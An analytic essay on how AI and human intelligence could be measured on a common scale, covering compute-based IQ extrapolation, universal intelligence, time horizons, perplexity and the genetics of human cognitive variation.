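A 2026 proposal extends the IQ scale beyond the human range by using effective compute, which has no human ceiling. It equates a tenfold increase in effective training compute with about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

The argument compares two curves. Models' success on a benchmark usually follows a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes about a tenfold increase in compute on average. On IQ tests that use item response theory, a person's chance of answering a question correctly also follows a logistic curve as IQ increases, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes around 50 points. If both rises represent the same improvement, ten times the compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points, and IQ is a logarithmic scale like decibels. The argument also relies on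 rank-based IQs agreeing closely with those from item response theory between about 70 and 145.

By this calculation, an IQ of 1,000, which is 900 points above average, would require 18 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At the tenfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate, that would take 18 years, but physical limits would probably intervene. The proposal estimates that better processors could provide about five orders of magnitude before reaching the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must release to erase a bit of information, and that better algorithms could provide perhaps five more. The remaining eight would have to come from vastly more energy and hardware. The proposal therefore predicts that superintelligence in the early 2030s will have an IQ of perhaps 300 to 500, unless AI greatly speeds up its own development, and suggests that an IQ of around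 2,000 may be impossible to build in the solar system.

The figure of 18 depends heavily on the exchange rate, becoming 36 at 25 points per tenfold increase and 9 at 100 points. That rate comes from comparing people's answers to a single question with models' answers to a whole benchmark. Models take longer to go from 10 to 90 percent on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks than on any one of its tasks, so the rate depends partly on the mix the benchmark's designers chose.

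One critic objected that the curves get their shape from how benchmarks are designed. Nobody publishes a benchmark that models already pass, and designers make benchmarks hard enough that models will take a while to pass them, so the curves would look much the same however fast AI was improving. The reply was that a logarithmic axis gives the simplest description, because it makes the curves symmetrical and similar in width. This is a fair reason to plot compute logarithmically, but it doesn't establish how many IQ points each step represents.

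The proposal also concedes that people 50 IQ points apart don't have brains that differ tenfold in computing power. It suggests that some brains may learn more efficiently or devote more of their neurons to abstract thought. Either could be true, but nobody has measured effective compute in a person, so the human side of the equation is based entirely on the width of the IQ distribution.

More direct evidence gives a lower rate. Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives IQ tests to language models, recorded a rise from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in the first half of 2026, or 15 to 20 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, that is 15 to 20 points per order of magnitude, which is below the proposed range, and an IQ of 1,000 would need 45 to 60 orders of magnitude. The proposal treats the result as a lower bound because a few weak areas hold down models' total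 scores. That may be right, but then the rate of 50 points applies to a hypothetical model with the same pattern of strengths as a person.

### A definition without people

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked on *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a measure in 2007 that makes no reference to humans. They defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ, where an environment is a situation in which an agent acts and receives rewards, and computable means that a program could simulate it. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves it. An agent therefore scores highly if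 it does well across many environments, especially simple ones.

In principle, a mouse, a person and a superintelligence all have scores on this scale, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. No algorithm can calculate K for every environment, so a real test would have to approximate it. The more serious problem is that K depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to write the programs.

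Switching between reference machines changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits. That is harmless in much of mathematics, but here each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. Suppose there are only two environments, a board game and a maze. Agent A earns 0.9 in the game and 0.1 in the maze, and agent B earns the reverse. On a machine that needs 2 bits to describe the game and 10 for the maze, A scores about 0.225 and B about 0.026. On a machine that needs 10 bits for the game and 2 for the maze, B scores almost nine times as much as A.

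Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that the problem is general. For any computable agent, however simple, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes, and other machines put AIXI close to the minimum. There is no agreed test of naturalness that picks out a single machine, so the objection that these machines are contrived does not settle which one to use. The room left above humans depends on that choice. If a machine gave people half the maximum score, no agent could score more than twice as high as they do.

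### Hours of human work

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time, where the length is how long the task takes skilled people. The formula is item response theory again, with the logarithm of the horizon h as the ability and the logarithm of the task length t as the difficulty:

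P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

For software and research tasks, the slope β averages roughly 0.6, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. In the original study, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

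Time has equal units and a true zero, and a time horizon could in principle exceed a human lifetime. But METR can time only the tasks that people finish. Even in its earlier set, it had to estimate about 24 of 170 task lengths because it had no successful human attempts to time. A horizon of a thousand years might mean that a model could build a software system that would take a thousand engineers a year, but in which no step would be difficult for a good engineer. Human time can't measure an insight that no human could have. Lewis makes a milder version of this point by asking how long an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

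The length of a task also depends on who does it. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired testers at tasks from METR's code. Time horizons also vary with the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated that in 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web page were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. For questions about videos, the length of the video was so weakly related to difficulty that a horizon based on it would have meant very little.

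Estimates become less stable as models complete nearly all the available tasks. METR (2026) found that correcting one error in its statistical model lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Real work may also be harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in the OpenAI data and 41 times as long as those in the Google data. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that the benchmarks overstate the rate of growth too.

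The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does not use the time tasks take humans. It started with nearly 40 benchmarks and treats each as a single question in item response theory. A model's score on a benchmark is a logistic function of α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can continue when models reach full marks on the older ones. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

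The size of a point on Epoch AI's index is a convention. Lewis notes that GPT-5 first scored 2.7, then 150 after Epoch AI changed the numbering. That change is as harmless as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but whether the points are equal steps depends on the choice of a logistic curve. A function that is straight between 0 and 100 percent fits the benchmark scores just as well. The index also compares models only with each other, so it can't place them above or below the human range unless people take a good number of the same benchmarks.

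Designers build benchmarks to test current models, and this can distort the trend. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow faster later that year. Lewis suggests that both accelerations may come from the tests. Designers were turning to mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, at which the new reasoning models excelled, and tests of these skills separate models more sharply. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, but if the explanation is right, the two measures are not independent evidence that progress sped up.

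### Predicting text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that developers should track how well their models predict text, a measure that requires neither test questions nor human comparisons. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well, and Pachocki believes that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that this process creates.

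OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities to appear at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

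The unit comes from information theory and applies equally to poor and excellent predictors, but it measures only prediction. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at guessing the next token than even quite small language models. A superintelligence's distance from the human range on this scale would therefore be a poor guide to its distance in science or strategy. Loss also has a floor, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows exactly where that floor is.

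Comparing models from different companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that perplexity covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models.

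Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists them. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models learn from rewards. Developers can change the number by adjusting how they train or how they format the evaluation. And a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary also gives Kaplan's examples, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

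| OpenAI model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 is the best of the four models at predicting text but only third on the Epoch index, so the two measures rank the models differently. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in models with downloadable weights does not show up in their loss. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

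### The same results on different axes

Lewis concludes that no single scale is the right one for measuring capability, and compares the steps between successive GPT models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in time horizons, but only about twice as large on an early version of the Epoch index. Many people who used the models thought the later step was the smaller of the two. So people who agree that each model was better than the last can still disagree about whether progress was speeding up.

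Horizons and the index differ mainly because one is roughly an exponential function of the other. On METR's tasks, Lewis finds, completing another 6 percent of the tasks goes with about one doubling of the horizon. An imaginary series of models that improves steadily by this rule would look like this:

| Model | Tasks completed | Time horizon | Doublings since the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 1 hour | 0 |
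| B | 46% | 2 hours | 1 |
| C | 52% | 4 hours | 2 |
| D | 58% | 8 hours | 3 |
| E | 64% | 16 hours | 4 |

A chart of the tasks completed is a straight line, while a chart of the horizon in hours curves steeply upward. In hours, the step from D to E equals all the progress from zero to D. In a real example from Lewis, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, that one upgrade was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings of the horizon, it was a step of 1.3.

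Lewis suspects that the exponential curve comes from how long people take to do tasks. That time seems to grow exponentially as tasks become harder for them, and studies of response times on test questions support this. Steady progress in ability would then produce exponential growth in horizons.

The horizon may also be right and our intuitions wrong. Our senses register brightness and loudness on a roughly logarithmic scale, and we might judge intelligence the same way. Lewis replies that we would then have to apply the exponential scale to people too. On that scale, a child who learns multiplication and eventually earns a doctorate in mathematics would have improved by many orders of magnitude, and a machine could be a thousand times better than the average expert but still far below the best one.

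The proposal about IQ and compute has the same ambiguity. When success on a benchmark rises from 10 to 90 percent, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 9 to 1, an 81-fold increase. We can describe the same curve by saying that ten times the compute adds 50 IQ points, which sounds like sharply diminishing returns, or that it multiplies the odds of success by 81, which sounds like increasing returns. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute will produce linear growth in capability, exponential growth or something in between, and the answer depends partly on the scale used to measure capability.

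Temperature once posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand differently as they warm, so the size of a degree depended on which liquid a thermometer used. Scientists settled the matter through a long process of refining both instruments and theory. A good theory of intelligence might eventually settle the size of a unit of intelligence too. Until then, Lewis observes, people can sometimes compare gaps without a unit. Nobody has a unit of democracy, but the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is clearly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. A long record of problems that a machine solves and no scientist can might similarly justify judging that the machine is further above the best scientist than the best scientist is above an average one, though not that it is three times as far above.

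## What makes people differ, and whether the same causes could carry a mind further

Even with a perfect scale, we could extrapolate from people to superintelligence only if the causes of human differences could also produce a mind beyond the human range. Among people who grow up with enough food and schooling, genes account for much of the difference in test scores, so this is partly a question about genetics. The standard genetic model, taken literally, implies that the best possible human would be far above anyone who has ever lived. Another argument from biology is that all human minds are minor variations on one design.

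### Why many small effects produce a bell curve

People carry different versions, or alleles, of the same short stretch of DNA at many sites. Everyone has two copies of each stretch, one from each parent. If thousands of sites each raise or lower a trait slightly, and their effects add together, then conceiving a child is like tossing thousands of coins and counting the heads. Most children end up near the middle, and by the central limit theorem the totals approach a normal curve. Turelli (2017) traces the idea in *Fisher's infinitesimal model* to Gregor Mendel, who suggested in 1866 that many inherited factors could together produce nearly continuous variation, and to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who clarified the connection in 1918.

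In the simplest version, n sites have equal effects, and the favourable allele at each site is exactly as common as the unfavourable one. A person carries 2n copies in all, of which n are favourable on average, with an SD of √(n/2). The best possible genotype has 2n favourable copies, which is n more than average, so its distance above the mean in SDs is

n / √(n/2) = √(2n)

| Sites (n) | Best genotype, in SDs above the mean | Chance of getting it at random |
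|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 1 in 10⁶ |
| 100 | 14 | 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| 1,000 | 45 | 1 in 10⁶⁰² |
| 10,000 | 141 | 1 in 10⁶⁰²¹ |

With only ten sites, about 7,800 people alive today would have the best genotype, so the human range would reach the genetic limit. With 10,000 sites, nobody would come close. The average person would have 10,000 of the 20,000 possible favourable copies, and the top person among 8.2 billion, 6.3 SDs above the mean, would have about 10,450. Even if the biological limit were very far away, random shuffling of genes would produce nobody far above the best humans we have seen. The absence of such people is therefore not evidence that the limit is close.

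The figure of 141 SDs counts only genetic differences. If genes account for half the variance in a trait, the measured SD is √2 times larger than the genetic SD, and the best genotype is 100 measured SDs above the mean. The distance is also smaller if favourable alleles are already common. When 90 percent of copies are favourable, the best genotype is only 47 genetic SDs above the mean. Breeders often use a model with infinitely many sites of infinitely small effect, which *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) describes as practical but biologically unrealistic. That model has no best genotype, because √(2n) grows without limit.

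All these versions assume that effects are additive, meaning that an allele has the same effect whatever other alleles a person carries. For the total to reach 141 SDs, the effects would have to stay additive in a combination of alleles that nobody has ever had.

### Hsu's super-intelligent humans

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu applied this model to intelligence and estimated that roughly 10,000 variants affect it. Hsu's group compared the DNA of several thousand people and found about 40 extra genetic differences between two people for each SD between their scores. But any two people in the sample differed at about 261,000 of the tested sites, give or take 1,500, and even after averaging over many pairs the noise was larger than the signal. Hsu therefore treats the result mainly as evidence that the number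 of variants isn't much above 10,000. The number can't be very small either, because each variant would then have a large effect and earlier studies would have found it.

Hsu calculates that with 10,000 variants, one SD corresponds to about 100 extra favourable alleles. The mathematician John von Neumann, at perhaps 6 SDs above the mean, would have about 600 more than the average person. Someone with the favourable allele at every site would be about 100 SDs above the mean. In *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, a popular version of the argument in Nautilus, Hsu predicts IQs "of order 1,000" but concedes that IQ scores may have no meaning in that range.

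Hsu's calculation leaves out how common each allele is, which makes a big difference. In an example elsewhere in the same paper, the average person has 1,000 unfavourable variants out of 10,000, and someone 3 SDs above the mean has 900. One SD is then about 33 variants. A person with no unfavourable variants would therefore be only about 30 SDs above the mean, with a nominal IQ of 550, which is still far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

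Test makers scale IQ scores to fit a bell curve, so the curve can't confirm the additive model. Studies of relatives are better evidence. Hsu reports IQ correlations of 0.82 for identical twins who grew up together, 0.47 for ordinary siblings and 0.05 for unrelated children in the same family. The correlations are roughly proportional to shared DNA, as they should be if genetic effects add up. Breeders also predict the milk yield of cattle quite well by adding up thousands of small genetic effects.

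Hsu describes biology as "linear combinations of nonlinear gadgets" and gives two reasons why differences between people look additive even though the brain is highly nonlinear. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so natural selection acts mainly on alleles that help by themselves. Many of the relevant variants are also rare, so they seldom occur together. If two variants each occur in one person in a hundred, usually only one person in ten thousand will have both. An interaction between them will barely show up in the statistics, however strongly it affects the few people who have both.

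But the point about rare variants also weakens the extrapolation. On that account, effects look additive among people because most combinations of variants hardly ever occur. An engineered genome with 10,000 favourable alleles would be a new combination, so statistics from existing people can't establish that the effects would still add up.

### Breeding far outside the original range

Plant and animal breeders have tested how far selection can push a trait. In 1896, researchers in Illinois began breeding one line of maize for high oil content and another for low. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports that the original kernels were 4 to 6 percent oil, and that after 100 generations those of the high line were 20 percent oil and those of the low line 1 percent. Protein content, which started at 8 to 12 percent, reached 32 percent in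 the line bred for high protein and 4 percent in the line bred for low protein.

The geneticist James Crow, quoted by Hsu, put the gap between the two oil lines at about 32 standard deviations of the original population. Judging by the percentages, the high line accounts for roughly 25 of these. The low line stopped responding to selection when it had almost no oil left to lose, but the high line was still responding after a century. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the gap, and none accounted for more than 2 percent of it. Hill adds that most of the response came from variation already present in the founding plants, though later mutations must have contributed.

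Breeding has changed chickens almost as dramatically. *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens* reports that a Virginia experiment started in 1957 with birds that weighed 878 grams (males) and 708 grams (females) at eight weeks. After 40 generations, the averages were 1,522 grams in the line bred for high weight and 181 grams in the line bred for low weight, according to *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross*. Commercial breeders achieved more. In a trial reported by Hill, a 1957 strain and a 2001 commercial strain ate the same modern feed, and at eight weeks the older strain weighed 0.81 kilograms and the newer one 3.95. Hsu gives the example of egg-laying, which has risen from about one egg a month in wild chickens to almost one a day.

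These experiments support the additive model's most important implication, that a population can contain the genetic material for individuals far beyond any of its members. They don't show that the model holds all the way to the best genotype. If 32 SDs correspond to 19 percentage points of oil, the kernels of a plant 141 SDs above the original average would be almost 90 percent oil, leaving hardly any room for the rest of the seed.

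Breeding also had side effects. Hill reports that intensive selection harmed fertility in dairy cattle and leg strength and survival in poultry. Breeders then selected for these traits too, and leg quality and survival in broilers improved. They could correct their mistakes because they worked in small steps, saw each generation grow up and bred only from the successful animals. Someone who edited thousands of sites in an embryo would have no such chance to notice problems along the way.

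### How far effects keep adding up

Geneticists call it epistasis when the effect of one gene depends on another. Hansen (2013) describes a consensus that epistasis has small and temporary effects on a population's response to selection, but also cites work in which systematic patterns of interaction mattered. *Estimating directional epistasis* explains that selection speeds up as favourable alleles accumulate if they strengthen one another, and slows down if they weaken one another. Researchers who crossed the heavy and light lines of Virginia chickens found many small effects, as the additive model predicts, but *Genetic analysis of an F2 intercross between two chicken lines divergently selected* also describes a network of six interacting sites.

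Recent simulations have not settled how much interactions between genes matter. In *Family-based selection* (2025), interactions slowed the response to selection, but after 100 generations the simulated populations reached a similar level with or without them. *Using deep learning models as a genetic architecture for the simulation* (2026) used neural networks of differing complexity to generate traits from genes. Traits generated by the most complex network responded slowly at first, but by generation 40 they had overtaken those from the moderately complex one, because selection gradually turned interactions into additive variation. Both simulations, like real breeding, proceed in small steps, so selection can keep adjusting to the current mix of genes. Jumping straight to the supposedly best genotype would not allow that adjustment.

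*How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by the founders of a gene-editing company, argues for going well beyond the human range. It estimates that 500 edits could make a child's IQ about 50 points higher than the parents', and notes that breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. But it recommends keeping the first generation of edited children close to the natural range, because data on side effects at the extremes are limited.

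In a discussion of the essay, a defender wrote that additive effects account for 50 to 80 percent of the heritable variance in traits like intelligence, and that evolution acts on such effects more easily. One critic replied that the effects might add up among living people but stop doing so as edits accumulate. Many variants may work by adjusting a brain setting, such as how readily neurons fire. If most people are a little below the best setting, every variant that raises it will look beneficial, but an embryo with all those variants could end up far above the best setting.

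Suppose, for example, that a setting has an average of 0 and an SD of 1, that the best value is 3, and that performance falls with the square of the distance from 3. The average person loses 9 points, someone at 1 loses 4, someone at 6 loses 9, and someone at 20 loses 289. Yet a straight line would account for about 95 percent of the variance in performance among the unedited population. Effects can therefore be almost perfectly additive among people even if performance would be very poor at 20 SDs. However, nobody has shown that intelligence depends on settings that editing would soon overshoot.

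Geneticists have reached mixed conclusions about extreme edits. In *Heritable polygenic editing*, Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025) calculated the effects of changing several disease-related sites at once. They predict that five edits would lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol by about five SDs, and they think editing could conceivably make large changes to intelligence one day. But many variants affect several traits, so a change that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. Variants with large effects also tend to be rare, which suggests that natural selection has been removing them and that large changes are usually harmful. Visscher and colleagues warn that some heavily edited embryos might not survive. One option they discuss would avoid extrapolation by allowing only combinations of protective alleles that already occur in living people.

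The biologist P. Z. Myers had raised a similar worry in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016). He compares Hsu to a novice who designs a car by choosing every component for speed and ends up with one nobody would want to drive. Myers also objects that 10,000 is half of all human genes, many of which must do other work. Comparing the two numbers is loose, because Hsu's figure counts variants, and one gene can contain several.

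Hsu points out that people with higher test scores live longer, even after researchers adjust for social status. This is good evidence that modest genetic gains in intelligence needn't harm health. It is weaker evidence about a person with thousands of extra favourable alleles, because small harms could add up. For example, someone might be fine with two alleles that each slightly weaken the heart, but not with ten.

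The body also limits human intelligence. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the energy the body burns at rest, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Natural selection may therefore have removed genetic variants that would have made people more intelligent but required more food or made births more dangerous. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced these disadvantages, so some of these variants might now be worth having. But a much larger brain would still need more blood and more cooling, and signals would take longer to cross it. A machine would have different physical limits.

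### One design with many small differences

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1990 that in a sexually reproducing species, all normal members must have the same complex adaptations. An adaptation such as vision needs many genes that work together. If a new mental ability required 20 genes and half the population had the right version of each, only about one person in a million would have all 20. That person's children would usually inherit an incomplete set.

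Natural selection can build a complex adaptation only in stages. Each new part has to be useful with the parts that nearly everyone already has, and it must spread through the species before later parts can depend on it. People can still inherit different versions of individual genes, but they can't have entirely different complex machinery.

Yudkowsky concludes that people's minds differ only slightly in design. The least and the most intelligent person both have a cortex, a hippocampus and the same other brain parts, even though the difference between them looks enormous to us, as in his "village idiot to Einstein" diagram. Minds with a different design could then differ from ours far more than ours differ from one another.

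Hsu and Yudkowsky both argue that sexual reproduction breaks up complex combinations of genes, which is why variation within a species is mostly additive. Both also conclude that the most intelligent people are nowhere near the limit of intelligence. But they draw different lessons from human variation. Hsu uses it to calculate how intelligent the existing human design could become, while Yudkowsky regards it as a small sample of differences that leaves out changes to the design itself.

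People with similar brains can perform differently. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Katja Grace (2015) criticises the argument that it must be easy to get from the lowest human level of intelligence to the highest because the brains at both levels are almost identical. The most intelligent people may simply have better-functioning versions of the same design.

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move. If a slow one has a broken fuel tank, a mechanic can make it fast in an afternoon, because engineers have already done nearly all the work of designing a fast car. Someone who has just built their first vehicle, with a top speed of two miles an hour, may need two centuries of engineering to make it as fast. Two vehicles can be equally slow for very different reasons, so you can't tell from their speeds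 how hard each would be to improve.

Harmful mutations could be the equivalent of the broken fuel tank. New ones keep appearing, and natural selection keeps removing them. If they cause much of the variation in intelligence, the width of the human range depends on the balance between these two processes, not on how hard it is to design a better mind. Grace allows that human variation would still be evidence about how hard design is if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

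Grace also notes that a dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and that AI passed the level of a dead human long ago but did not then quickly surpass living humans. A commenter objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which matters most. Grace agreed that this difference was important but said it supported the point, because similar-looking brains can still differ in a crucial way.

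The same commenter suggested that computers might quickly become better versions of an existing design. Grace doubted this, arguing that the best AI at any time is the best that people know how to build, so it would be strange to have a good design and only broken examples of it. More recent experience counts against this reply. The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 showed that training a model to reason can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text, which suggests that a system can contain abilities its makers haven't yet learned to use.

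Hsu's data give some support to Grace's account of human variation. The data were noisy, but pairs of people with below-average scores tended to have more genetic differences than pairs with above-average scores. We would expect this if the rarer version of a gene is usually the harmful one. If so, Hsu's best possible genome would mostly consist of the common version of each gene, and the person who had it would be an ordinary human without the usual defects. We could then use human variation to estimate how well our design could work without defects, but not how well a different design could work.

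### Causes that do not vary among people

A superintelligence could also have advantages that no person has in any degree. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. The middle column here adds the human case for comparison:

| Property | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A few hundred words a minute | Several books in seconds |
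| Processing speed | Limited by neurons | Rises with faster chips or more of them |
| Memory | A few items in mind at once | Far larger working memory, and large parts of the internet memorised |
| Changing hardware | Impossible | Possible, perhaps even while running |
| Copying | Impossible | Exact copies of both program and memories |
| Sharing experience | Mainly by talking, writing and showing | Direct transfer of recorded experience or of what was learned from it |

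Nobody can copy their mind, so people don't differ in their ability to do it, and studies of human differences can't show how useful copying would be. Suppose a test score Y depends on some factor X, so that Y = bX + everything else, and that X is unrelated to the rest. X then contributes b² × Var(X) to the variance in scores. If X is the same for everyone, Var(X) is zero and so is the contribution, however large b is. For example, oxygen explains none of the differences in marks between people in an exam hall, because they all breathe the same air, even though they need oxygen to think.

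A factor can help raise a whole population's scores by two SDs and still contribute almost nothing to the differences within one generation. Schooling is a real example. According to Hsu, American adults in 1900 averaged about seven years of schooling, and raw scores on some intelligence tests have since risen by the equivalent of 30 IQ points. Longer schooling is probably one of several causes. Yet nearly all the twins in a modern study have had many years of compulsory education, so schooling explains little of the variation among them.

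People differ somewhat in mental speed and memory, and we can study whether those who are faster or remember more do better. But most adults can repeat a list of between five and nine digits, while a machine can hold millions of words. Extending a trend across that gap is at least as risky as assuming that genetic effects stay additive for 141 SDs. The trend might flatten because extra memory stops helping, or steepen because a mind that can consider an entire field of research at once finds connections that nobody could find piece by piece.

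The effects of speed and copying will also depend on the task. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a mathematician could do a century's thinking in a year, but a chemist's year-long experiment will still take a year. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues describe how developers could instead train one specialist AI, run as many copies as they needed and stop them later without losing anything. But the copies would share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them might be less useful than a thousand different experts.

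Digital minds have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation could in principle use less energy, and that digital systems must convert signals whenever they interact with the physical world. They also discuss machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world partly because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of raw data may have less need for such models and might never develop them. Training on human writing seems to give AI systems many human abstractions, but it is unclear whether this fully solves the problem.

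Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together. They expect any plateau to depend on diminishing returns or on limits to computing power. Researchers can study both by giving the same AI system more time or memory, or running more copies of it, and measuring how much the results improve, which nobody can do with people.

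## How wide the human range is, measured against what lies below and above it

Whether people differ a lot or a little in intelligence depends on the comparison. The gap between two people may be tiny next to the gap between a mouse and a person. But computers took about half a century to get from beginner's chess to championship chess, so the human range on that task was very wide. The two comparisons lead to different expectations about how quickly machines will pass through the human range and how far beyond it they will be able to go.

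### Einstein and the "village idiot"

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts two ways of drawing intelligence as a line. In the everyday version, the "village idiot" is at the left end and Einstein at the right, because people spend their lives dealing only with other people. In Yudkowsky's version, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and the line continues far to the right.

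Yudkowsky means the line to show distances between brain designs. Since people all share one design, Einstein can have had only small improvements, which Yudkowsky calls "engine tweaks". He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein and the village idiot apart. That is weak evidence that the gap between them is small, because most people couldn't tell a great string theorist from a mediocre one either, and that difference still matters to physics.

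The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was astonished, because he had always imagined something like a computer the size of a planet at that end. He admits that this is reasoning from science fiction. His better evidence that minds could be far to the right of Einstein is that the brain does some simple things badly. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration, even though trillions of synapses are firing.

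Bostrom adopted the diagram in *Superintelligence*. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) summarises his view as being that the village idiot and Einstein probably differ less than Einstein and a superintelligence would. Bostrom uses this to argue that AI could improve very quickly once it nears human level. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014) explains that he treats the speed of improvement as the effort people put in divided by the difficulty of making progress. He suggests that we may overestimate the difficulty of improving subhuman systems because they all look equally stupid to us. A machine could rise steadily from mouse to chimpanzee without impressing anyone, and then seem to jump from village idiot to genius.

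Grace doubts that the overall argument for a rapid rise works. A commenter on her summary points out that this part of the argument explains why people might fail to notice progress, but not why progress would be fast.

### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts, a research group that Grace co-founded, measures the range in *The range of human intelligence* by how well people do tasks they care about, and finds it wide compared with the space below it. A person in a coma can do almost nothing, and the group's impression is that such people aren't isolated outliers. Even at recognising a cat, some people do barely better than someone in a coma, and others are spread across the levels between them and the best.

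The distance from mediocre to excellent also looks large. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. People's paintings range from some that are arguably hard to tell from a monkey's to some that are hard to tell from a photograph.

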